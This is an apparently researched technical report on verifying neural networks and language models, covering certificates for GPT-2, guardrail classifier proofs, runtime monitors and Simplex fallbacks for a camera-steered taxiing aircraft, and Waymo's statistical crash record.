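These certificates are not proofs. Zhang and colleagues approximate the whole network near the prompt with a linear function, which is sound only with a valid bound on the error. They use this approximation for GPT-2's 20 most likely tokens. For the other 50,237, they bound how far the model's last internal vector can move, since that vector determines every token's score. They estimate this bound by measuring the movement under 20 sampled perturbations and multiplying the result by a safety factor.

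Zhang and colleagues originally set the factor to 1.5, then raised it to 2.0 after an attack broke two of the certificates. The change lowered the certified share at the largest distance from 54% to 40%. Attacks have found no further false certificates in 450 tests on the two models' final outputs, but there is no mathematical reason why 2.0 should be enough. GPT-2's embeddings represent an eight-token prompt with 6,144 numbers. For a linear function that weights them all equally, the worst perturbation moves the output about 78 times as far as a typical random one.

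Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for a limit that is always valid. On a tiny four-layer transformer, this limit was 75 to about 2,000 times their estimate, which would make most certificates impossible.

They also certified claims about single attention heads, such as that a head keeps giving at least 20% of its attention to a particular token, with a more worrying result. In GPT-2's first layer, at ε = 0.005, they certified this claim in 85.4% of 480 cases, but it survived an attack in only 44.8%. A sound method can never certify more cases than survive an attack. Unless the two figures measure different things, at least 195 of the certificates are false. The safety factor cannot be the reason, because the method doesn't use it in the first layer.

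Even a perfect certificate of this kind would guarantee little about other prompts. According to Zhang and colleagues, distances of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest change of token. A ball of that radius therefore contains only one real prompt, and anyone can find GPT-2's next token for that prompt by running the model once. The certificates are more useful for their stated purpose of testing whether something researchers have observed inside a model is stable or an accident of one input.

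### Proofs about one part of a model

A verifier can cover real changes of wording more easily if it checks only one component. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studies how far a single attention head's output can move in a chosen direction. If the tokens' vectors can vary anywhere within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens, because the query and keys both vary and are multiplied together. But if each position has a fixed list of possible tokens, an exact answer is quick to compute.

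This is surprising, since 20 positions with ten possible tokens each allow 10^20 prompts. The reason is that the choices separate. The head's output is a weighted average,

(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where v is the value the head reads from a token and w is a positive weight that depends on that token and the query. Once the query token is fixed, the average can reach a target t only if w₁(v₁ − t) + w₂(v₂ − t) + … can reach zero. Each term depends on one position alone, so the verifier can pick the best token for each position separately. That takes about 2,000 small calculations for each target, and a few targets are enough to home in on the maximum.

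The shortcut works only in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at each position also depends on the tokens at other positions, so the token choices can no longer be considered separately. For small continuous changes, Ataei presented a different method and tested it on every head of GPT-2. Its bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than CROWN's.

Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff verify one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They study the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret language models. These networks translate a layer's activity into a short list of features with readable labels, which a safety auditor might rely on to spot a dangerous request. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changes the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture.

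Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far the simplified network can differ from the real layer. They want to cover every combination of synonyms in a sentence without listing them all, so for each word they take the smallest convex shape that contains the embeddings of its synonyms. But the bounds become too loose as the shapes pass through the network, so for each layer they instead build a new set from the internal vectors of sample sentences. The proof is valid for that set, but an untested combination of synonyms may fall outside it.

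One proposal is to connect the layers by proving that every possible output of one layer lies inside the input set of the next. This is the same idea as an invariant for a car's controller. It doesn't work yet because, for example, the set for layer 6 of GPT-2 is about five times too small. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* expresses optimism that similar methods will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

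Better verifiers would not be enough, however, because the property is often false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless or even correct, since synonyms are rarely exact, so it is again hard to specify what should stay the same.

### The last layer of a guardrail classifier

Many companies use a second model, called a guardrail classifier, to screen a language model's prompts or responses for harmful content. Kezins and colleagues trained three such classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on toxic text and tried to prove that the classifiers flag everything in a harmful region.

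Kezins and colleagues start their proof just before the classifier's last layer, after it has turned the whole prompt into one list of numbers x. The last layer computes w·x + b and converts the result into a probability. The researchers recorded x for 10,000 toxic prompts and drew a box around these points, rotated to fit them closely. The linear score w·x + b has its minimum at a corner of the box, so one calculation shows whether the classifier flags everything inside. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of points.

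Every version failed for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues overstate these failures by calling them safety holes, as an example with two numbers per prompt shows. Suppose the toxic prompts lie at (0, 1), (6, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 2), and the classifier flags any point where x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 is above zero. The prompts score 1, 7, 7 and 1, so it flags them all. The box around them also contains the corner (0, 2), which scores −2, although no toxic prompt is near it. With hundreds or thousands of numbers per prompt, a box has vastly more empty corners. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn a failing point back into text, so they don't know whether any prompt maps to that point.

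The boxes also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones poorly. The single box for GPT-2 had a precision of only 56% because it enclosed many harmless test prompts. A classifier that passed the test would have to block those prompts. The box for Llama-3.1-8B captured only 23% of new toxic prompts, so a successful proof would not have covered the rest.

Kezins and colleagues therefore also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculated how much of their probability the classifier flags. At the threshold that best balanced missed toxic prompts against false alarms, the certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. The calculation is exact for the fitted distributions, but real prompts may not follow them, especially prompts written to get past the classifier. In either case, the layers that turn a prompt into x, which hold nearly all of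 the model's parameters, remain unverified.

### Automata and compact proofs

Another option is to replace the transformer with something easier to reason about. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted automaton. This reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states and multiplies the weights of its moves. With one state and weights of 0.5 for reading an "a" and 0.5 for stopping, the string "aaa" gets 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Algorithms exist for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

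The translation has two steps and applies to a single-layer transformer. First, Agarwal and colleagues rewrite attention as a recurrent network that keeps running totals as it reads. Their formulas use the last token's query from the beginning, but a network reading from left to right doesn't have that query until it reaches the last token. Keeping separate totals for each possible last token fixes this, but with GPT-2's vocabulary that means 50,257 sets.

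Second, they fill in a table with the network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length, then compress the table into an automaton. With GPT-2's vocabulary, beginnings and endings of at most one token already give 2.5 billion entries, and a limit of two tokens gives about 6 × 10^18. The method is practical only for very small vocabularies or with some way of filling in part of the table. Agarwal and colleagues also provide a statistical test for whether a model's responses come from a distribution close to some weighted automaton. The test needs only samples, so an outsider could run it, but its result holds only with a stated confidence.

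Compact proofs keep the original model and use human understanding of it to shorten the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one attention layer to return the largest of several numbers. This task has an exact specification, so they could prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy.

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. A model that takes four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and each additional number multiplies this by 64. If the weights show that the model gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead group the inputs, for example by their largest and last numbers, and bound the worst case in each of at most 4,096 groups. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave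 shorter proofs, and that explanations closer to what the model does gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of neural networks, and cites later work on them by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

The main obstacle is that the explanation leaves out many small irregularities in a trained model's weights, which have no apparent pattern. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof must allow for all of them pushing in the wrong direction at once, and these allowances compound from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest that larger models may require a weaker guarantee, about typical behaviour instead of the worst case.

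### Model size, input set and guarantee compared

| Work | Model | Input set | Property | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues, one prompt | Whole models, 4–70 billion parameters | One prompt | Probability that a short response passes a check | Proved bounds, often too wide to settle the question |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | The same | A collection of jailbreak prompts | Share of prompts that are risky | 95% or 99% confidence |
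| Zhang and colleagues | Whole BERT-tiny (4.4 million) and GPT-2 (124 million) | Embeddings very close to one prompt's | Same label or next token | Calibrated by testing |
| Ataei | One attention head, tested on GPT-2 | Listed tokens, or small changes to what the head reads | Limit on the head's output in one direction | Proved |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2 and others, one layer at a time | Internal vectors around those of sample sentences | Simplified network stays close to the layer | Proved for each layer separately |
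| Kezins and colleagues | Last layer of classifiers with up to 8 billion parameters | Regions around the internal vectors of toxic prompts | Classifier flags the whole region | Exact for boxes, which all failed; probabilistic for fitted distributions |
| Agarwal and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Strings up to a chosen length | Closeness to a weighted automaton | Approximate, with a statistical test |
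| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformers without other components | Every input of a toy task | Minimum accuracy | Proved |

Only BEAVER proves results about real prompts for whole models of a useful size, and each proof covers a single prompt. Proving every prompt separately would give complete coverage for a system that accepts only prompts from a fixed list, such as a help desk with a menu of questions and very short answers, because no other prompt could reach the model. BEAVER verified 300 prompts in less than 25 minutes by working on 32 at once, so a million would take about two months on one graphics processor.

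## A taxiing aircraft steered by camera, and proofs that go around the network

TaxiNet is a neural network from Boeing, part of an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways by camera. It estimates from each picture how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees it points away from the line's direction. A controller turns these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

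The two properties to prove in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) came from an industrial partner and set exact limits on the aircraft's movement. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, because it would then be off the taxiway, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because steering back would be difficult. The input set is harder to specify than these properties.

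### Why nobody can write down the set of runway images

A proof about the whole loop has to cover every image the camera could take. One version of the system shrinks its images to 8 × 16 grey pixels. At 256 levels of brightness, that still allows about 10^308 images, nearly all of which look like television static. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz (not the Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021) point out that the specification would have to define all the images that look like a runway. Nobody has such a definition for runways, or for photographs of cats.

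The same position can also produce many different images, depending on the light, the skid marks and whether the camera is next to a painted dash or a gap. A small ball of images around each photograph covers pixel noise but not these changes. If the geometry of a scene is known exactly, a verifier can calculate what the camera would see, but real runways are seldom documented that well.

### A generator in place of the camera

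Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network that draws runway images:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with a known position and heading, along a 200-metre stretch of one runway.
2. They trained a generator to produce similar images, while a second network tried to tell its images from the simulator's. The generator takes four numbers: the position, the heading and two "latent" numbers that account for other variation, such as the painted dashes.
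3. They trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator, because verifiers could not handle the original design.
4. They fed the small generator's images directly into the network that estimates the aircraft's position. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.

With so few inputs, they could analyse the closed loop. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any latent values could cause, then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might enter next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these moves from it leads off the runway.

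They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The runway cells they did not prove safe are near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn back. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of straight ahead reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

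Both proofs hold for every image the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked how well these images cover the simulator's by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest one the generator could produce for the same position and heading. Most of the distances were small, but the researchers did not expect exact matches. The proofs therefore probably cover images similar to the 10,000 training images, but none of the training images themselves. Extending the proofs to a ball of nearby images around each generated image would help, but the researchers left this to later work.

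The researchers also narrowed the range of the latent numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often drew flawed images near the ends. This is reasonable, since no camera would take those pictures, but it shows how much the input set depends on their judgement. The distance test assumes that the training images are representative, and those all came from one simulator and one short stretch of runway. The researchers also left other weather and times of day for later work.

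### Better proofs and better generators

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) tightened the analysis by treating two rounds of the loop as one large network, so fewer errors build up between rounds. This shrank the computed region where the taxiing aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240. They also introduced a harder test, in which a car with a camera must brake before hitting a stationary obstacle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and 3,868 of these remained unresolved.

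In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the remaining 3,464, using 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of these crashes would have happened with any controller. At the strongest braking the test allows, about 7.9 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop. By the same formula, the car is too close to the obstacle to stop in time in nearly a third of the grid.

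The complete result applies to the older generator, whose images are poor. They score 0.449 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the simulator's pictures. Akinwande and colleagues built a new generator that scores 0.713 in grey and 0.823 in colour. Its latent numbers represent physical conditions such as lighting, so researchers can state which conditions a proof covers. For the colour version, they have settled 82% of the cells, and nearly all of the rest still need to be analysed.

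To get that far, they replaced the test's original position-estimating network with one that is easier to verify but has distance errors more than twice as large. They also acknowledge that nothing formally connects their generator to a real camera.

### Leaving the network out

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming nothing about the images or the network. They use *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which splits a proof about a system into two statements:

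- As long as the estimates satisfy a condition A, the controller keeps the aircraft safe.
- The camera and TaxiNet always satisfy A.

If both are true, the aircraft is safe. The first statement involves only the controller and the aircraft's motion, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest A that makes this statement true, which rules out only the sequences of estimates that could lead to a violation. They consider the second statement infeasible to prove, so a program called a *runtime monitor* checks A during operation instead.

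Their simplest version divides the taxiway into three bands, with the middle one reaching 2.7 metres to each side of the centreline. It also divides the heading into roughly straight (within about 11.7 degrees), left and right. The aircraft starts in the middle, pointing straight, and can reach seven of the nine combinations without breaking a safety property. The table gives the result of each command:

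| State | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: middle, pointing straight | E | A | G |
| B: middle, pointing left | Turned too far | E | A |
| C: middle, pointing right | A | G | Turned too far |
| D: left band, pointing straight | Off the taxiway | D | C |
| E: left band, pointing left | Turned too far | Off the taxiway | D |
| F: right band, pointing straight | B | F | Off the taxiway |
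| G: right band, pointing right | F | Off the taxiway | Turned too far |

Every state has at least one safe command. If a state had none, the derivation would work backwards and also forbid the commands that lead to it.

The next step is to translate forbidden commands into forbidden estimates. The controller steers left if the network reports C, F or G, and steers right if it reports B, D or E. For the other three estimates, including A, it goes straight. In state G only steering left is safe, so the network must report C, F or G. Reporting C would be wrong about the position but harmless. In state A, any of the nine estimates is acceptable for one step.

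Suppose the aircraft is in A and the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft points left. The controller steers right, which takes the aircraft to G. If the network's next estimate is "middle, pointing straight", the controller would steer straight and the aircraft would leave the taxiway, but the monitor rejects this estimate and stops the system.

### What the monitor knows

A monitor can detect when the network is dangerously wrong, even though the aircraft gets its position only from the network. The monitor is given the starting state and receives every estimate. From these it can compute each command and use the table to follow the aircraft's true state without the camera, a method navigators call dead reckoning. The monitor for this grid has seven states, one for each row. On finer grids, the published sizes also match one state per reachable position, up to 301 states when the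 taxiway has 101 bands. Building the 301-state monitor took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the table describes the aircraft's motion. According to the table, an aircraft in state A that goes straight stays in A forever. A real aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 11 degrees to one side drifts sideways by almost a metre per second, so it could cross the middle band in about six seconds. Wind and slippery ground would cause further errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues believe the method can be extended to continuous motion. They also note that a monitor with access to the true position, perhaps from other sensors, could allow more estimates.

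A monitor that stops the aircraft too often would be useless, so they used TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images to estimate how often it would stop. The probability of a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Their published error rates for one version allow a rough calculation on the simple grid. In state A, the network misreads a straight heading as left about 30% of the time, and the monitor would stop the aircraft within two steps in about 8% of journeys.

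### Guarantees from measured error rates

If some risk is acceptable, one can calculate how likely the network's errors are to cause an accident. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces TaxiNet with a table of how often the network gives each estimate in each true state. Like randomized smoothing, this method works for a network of any size.

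They built separate tables for bright and dark images, since TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline in 40 steps, if it starts in the centre and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Highest probability of straying |
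|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all the images, as earlier work did, so it doesn't show how well the system does in good light or how badly it does in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for journeys in which the light changes in an unknown order. If the probability of an error in each stretch is at most ε, whatever the light, then the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The rule needs a condition on the aircraft's state, much like an invariant, that holds at the start of each stretch and still holds at the end. Even with ε = 1%, the bound for 100 stretches is 63%.

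These probabilities depend on the images being representative. The calculation also draws a new error at every step, based only on the aircraft's state and the light. But a network that misreads a skid mark will probably misread it again in the next picture. A run of identical errors can push an aircraft off course faster than scattered ones.

Another option is to correct the estimates during operation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this for a car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. The method starts from a *perception contract*, which lists the estimates the network might give in each true state. The true state is unknown during a drive, so the method uses the contract in reverse to find all the true states that could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these. For example, if the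 network reports a gap of 30 metres and the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 35, the controller uses 22.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in 45 simulated scenarios in which the uncorrected system had broken a safety rule. The correction prevented this in 33 of them (73%) and made those drives only 2.8% longer on average. The guarantee would hold if the list of possible true states always included the real one. But they learned the list from data with another neural network, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the list was incomplete. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, favours runtime monitors for perception systems that nobody can fully verify, but warns that monitor thresholds tuned on data are not formal guarantees.

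### A simple controller to fall back on

When a monitor rejects an estimate or a command, something else has to take control. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that hasn't been verified. The system runs the fast program first, allows it only to rearrange the list, and checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program has bugs.

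This works because checking a sorted list is easy. There is often no way to check whether a steering command is correct, so the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha described in 2001, checks its consequences. Simplex combines a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. Before carrying out a command from the complex controller, it predicts where the command would lead. If the simple controller could still recover from there, Simplex carries out the command, even though it may be a poor one. Otherwise, it rejects the command. Crenshaw's 2008 thesis describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

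Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller is based on the 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha trusts the older design because it is simple and has a long record, which is a different kind of evidence from a proof.

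Sha lists three things that engineers must verify in such a design: that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the software that switches between them, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the design allows for. Engineers can prove all this without analysing the neural network, which makes Simplex attractive for networks too large to verify.

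Two problems remain when the complex part is a camera network. The monitor must detect a fault in time, and its information may come from the network it is checking. The car in the ACAS Xu discussion closes on another at 30 metres per second and needs 90 metres to brake. If the monitor takes two seconds to react, it must act when the gap is still 150 metres. If it gets the gap from the same camera network, and the network overestimates it by 40 metres, the monitor acts when the true gap is 110 metres. Braking then starts at 50 metres, and the cars collide at 20 metres per second. The sorting system avoids this problem because its check reads the list directly. A Simplex monitor needs its own source of information about the world, or at least a proven limit on how wrong the network can be.

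The other problem is that the system needs a safe state to fall back to. Păsăreanu and colleagues' monitor aborts, which suits a slow aircraft on a quiet taxiway, but a stationary aircraft on an active runway is itself a hazard. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that halts a robot at the first violation and then rejects every later action. The language model cannot override the halt, even to put down a heavy object that the robot is holding over someone. An aircraft in flight cannot halt, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

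### Safety as a property of the whole system

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. In *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), she concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Parts that all work as designed can still cause an accident through the way they interact, and a system can be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable. Sha's example of a safe system with an unreliable part is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify that a patient won't press the button far too often, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

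One of Leveson's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open. The crew member responsible for closing them was asleep, and the captain could not see the doors and had no warning light. The crew had also filled tanks to lower the bow, because the ramp at Zeebrugge did not reach the upper car deck. The car deck had no dividing walls, which let vehicles drive on easily but also let water spread freely. The people who designed the ship, the harbour and the timetable had each made decisions that seemed sensible from their own point of view.

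A sister ship had earlier made the same crossing safely with its doors open, so the open doors alone did not sink the ship. But somebody failed to close them, so the sinking is not a pure case of reliable parts causing an accident. The ACAS Xu collisions are a cleaner example, because they happened even though the networks met several of their proved properties and the simulated sensors and aircraft worked perfectly.

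Leveson's view also casts doubt on relying too heavily on monitors and fallbacks. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) ranks redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, partly because they add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove hazards or to separate parts so that a mistake in one does not quickly affect the others. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their errors.

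For the taxiing aircraft, such a measure could be as simple as using the system only in good light. Watson and colleagues calculate that this lowers the highest probability of straying from 55.1% to 3.0% without any change to the network. A 3% risk over 40 steps is still far too high for regular use, so the network would also have to improve, or something else would have to catch its errors.

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive requirements for the network by starting from the system's safety properties and working back to the network's estimates. This gives an engineer something specific to require of the network, which the principle that safety belongs to the system does not. The requirements can be quite different from accuracy. On the simple grid, a network that always reported the middle band but got the heading right would never break the condition, although its position would be wrong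 whenever the aircraft was in an outer band. Their industrial partner is using requirements of this kind to help decide what TaxiNet has to get right.

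## Driverless cars, and statistical evidence for a whole system

A driverless taxi runs large neural networks on data from cameras, radar and lasers, and no verifier can prove that such a car drives safely. Its operator can count crashes instead. Every mile driven tests the networks together with the sensors, the hardware's rounding, the fallbacks and the remote staff who help when the software can't handle a situation, so a crash record is evidence about the whole system. But it can support only a statistical guarantee, whose strength depends on how far the cars have driven.

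### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of r per mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect the next. The probability that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn).

If a car has fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. An operator whose car has driven 3/r miles without a fatal crash can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. This means that a car with a rate of exactly r would pass the test only one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance that this car's rate is below r.

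Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would need to travel about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

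A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A car whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would need roughly 6 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating any improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

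### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation has a much stricter target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software whose probability of failure in a 10-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the average wait for one failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once cuts the wait to 114 years, and the zero-failure rule would require three times as long.

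Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, the death rate on American roads with human drivers is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 3,000 times the rate Butler and Finelli considered. Road traffic is dangerous enough for a large fleet to collect useful statistics within a few years.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten the test. One is to extrapolate from debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 after its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, removing 23 would be enough, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second.

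Another way to make a system more reliable is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. Testing cannot confirm that independence. If the true rate of joint failure were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failures. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than they would be if failures were independent.

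Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure shrinks to 1.3 years. Cars and aircraft don't benefit, because they process many inputs per second.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its 2026 analysis compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

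| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The ranges allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for any error in the human benchmark. Chance has little effect on the benchmark because it is based on billions of miles, but errors in how Waymo constructed it could have a larger effect.

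Waymo started with police records of crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Finally, it raised the figure for injury crashes because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without this last step, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

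The result also depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes in the benchmark. Without San Francisco, the reduction is 73%. If the adjustment for unreported crashes is also removed, it is 60%, but this is a deliberately conservative figure because leaving out the adjustment biases the comparison against Waymo. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

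The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, although in Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because they must report crashes but not mileage.

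Some differences between Waymo and human drivers remain. Waymo lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. That average is the right baseline for estimating how many injuries the service prevents, but beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

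### What the record says about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them and drove off. If this were the only death in the record, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the national human rate of 1.09. The national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads.

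The drop in serious injuries suggests that deaths are probably lower too, since that category includes them. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about human mistakes, but they cannot reveal a fatal mistake that only the software would make.

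### Which miles count

The zero-failure rule assumes a constant failure rate. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation therefore holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo keeps changing both, but its analysis combines data from all its software versions, on the grounds that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics and that researchers routinely combine data on different manufacturers' emergency brakes.

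Combining data from different software versions is a reasonable way to estimate how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but the combined record is much weaker evidence about the next release. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show on its own record that it was safer than human drivers. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would take about three weeks. To show the same for deaths, the release would need 275 million miles without one. That would take the fleet more than a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the software by then.

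Miles driven on earlier releases still provide some evidence about the current one, because most of the system stays the same between releases. How much evidence they provide depends on an engineering argument that the changes have not introduced a new danger, and that argument cannot come from the crash record.

An average over all conditions can also hide a dangerous one, as it did when Watson and colleagues combined TaxiNet's results for bright and dark images. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving in it. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

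### The freeway failures of November 2026

Waymo's cars began driving on California freeways in November 2025. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July.

The problem recurred on November 5, when three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides throughout the United States.

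Waymo's recall filing lists 11 incidents since the beginning of October in which its driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (2026). Three of them happened on November 9, after Waymo had restricted where the cars could drive to prevent such incidents. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall on November 20.

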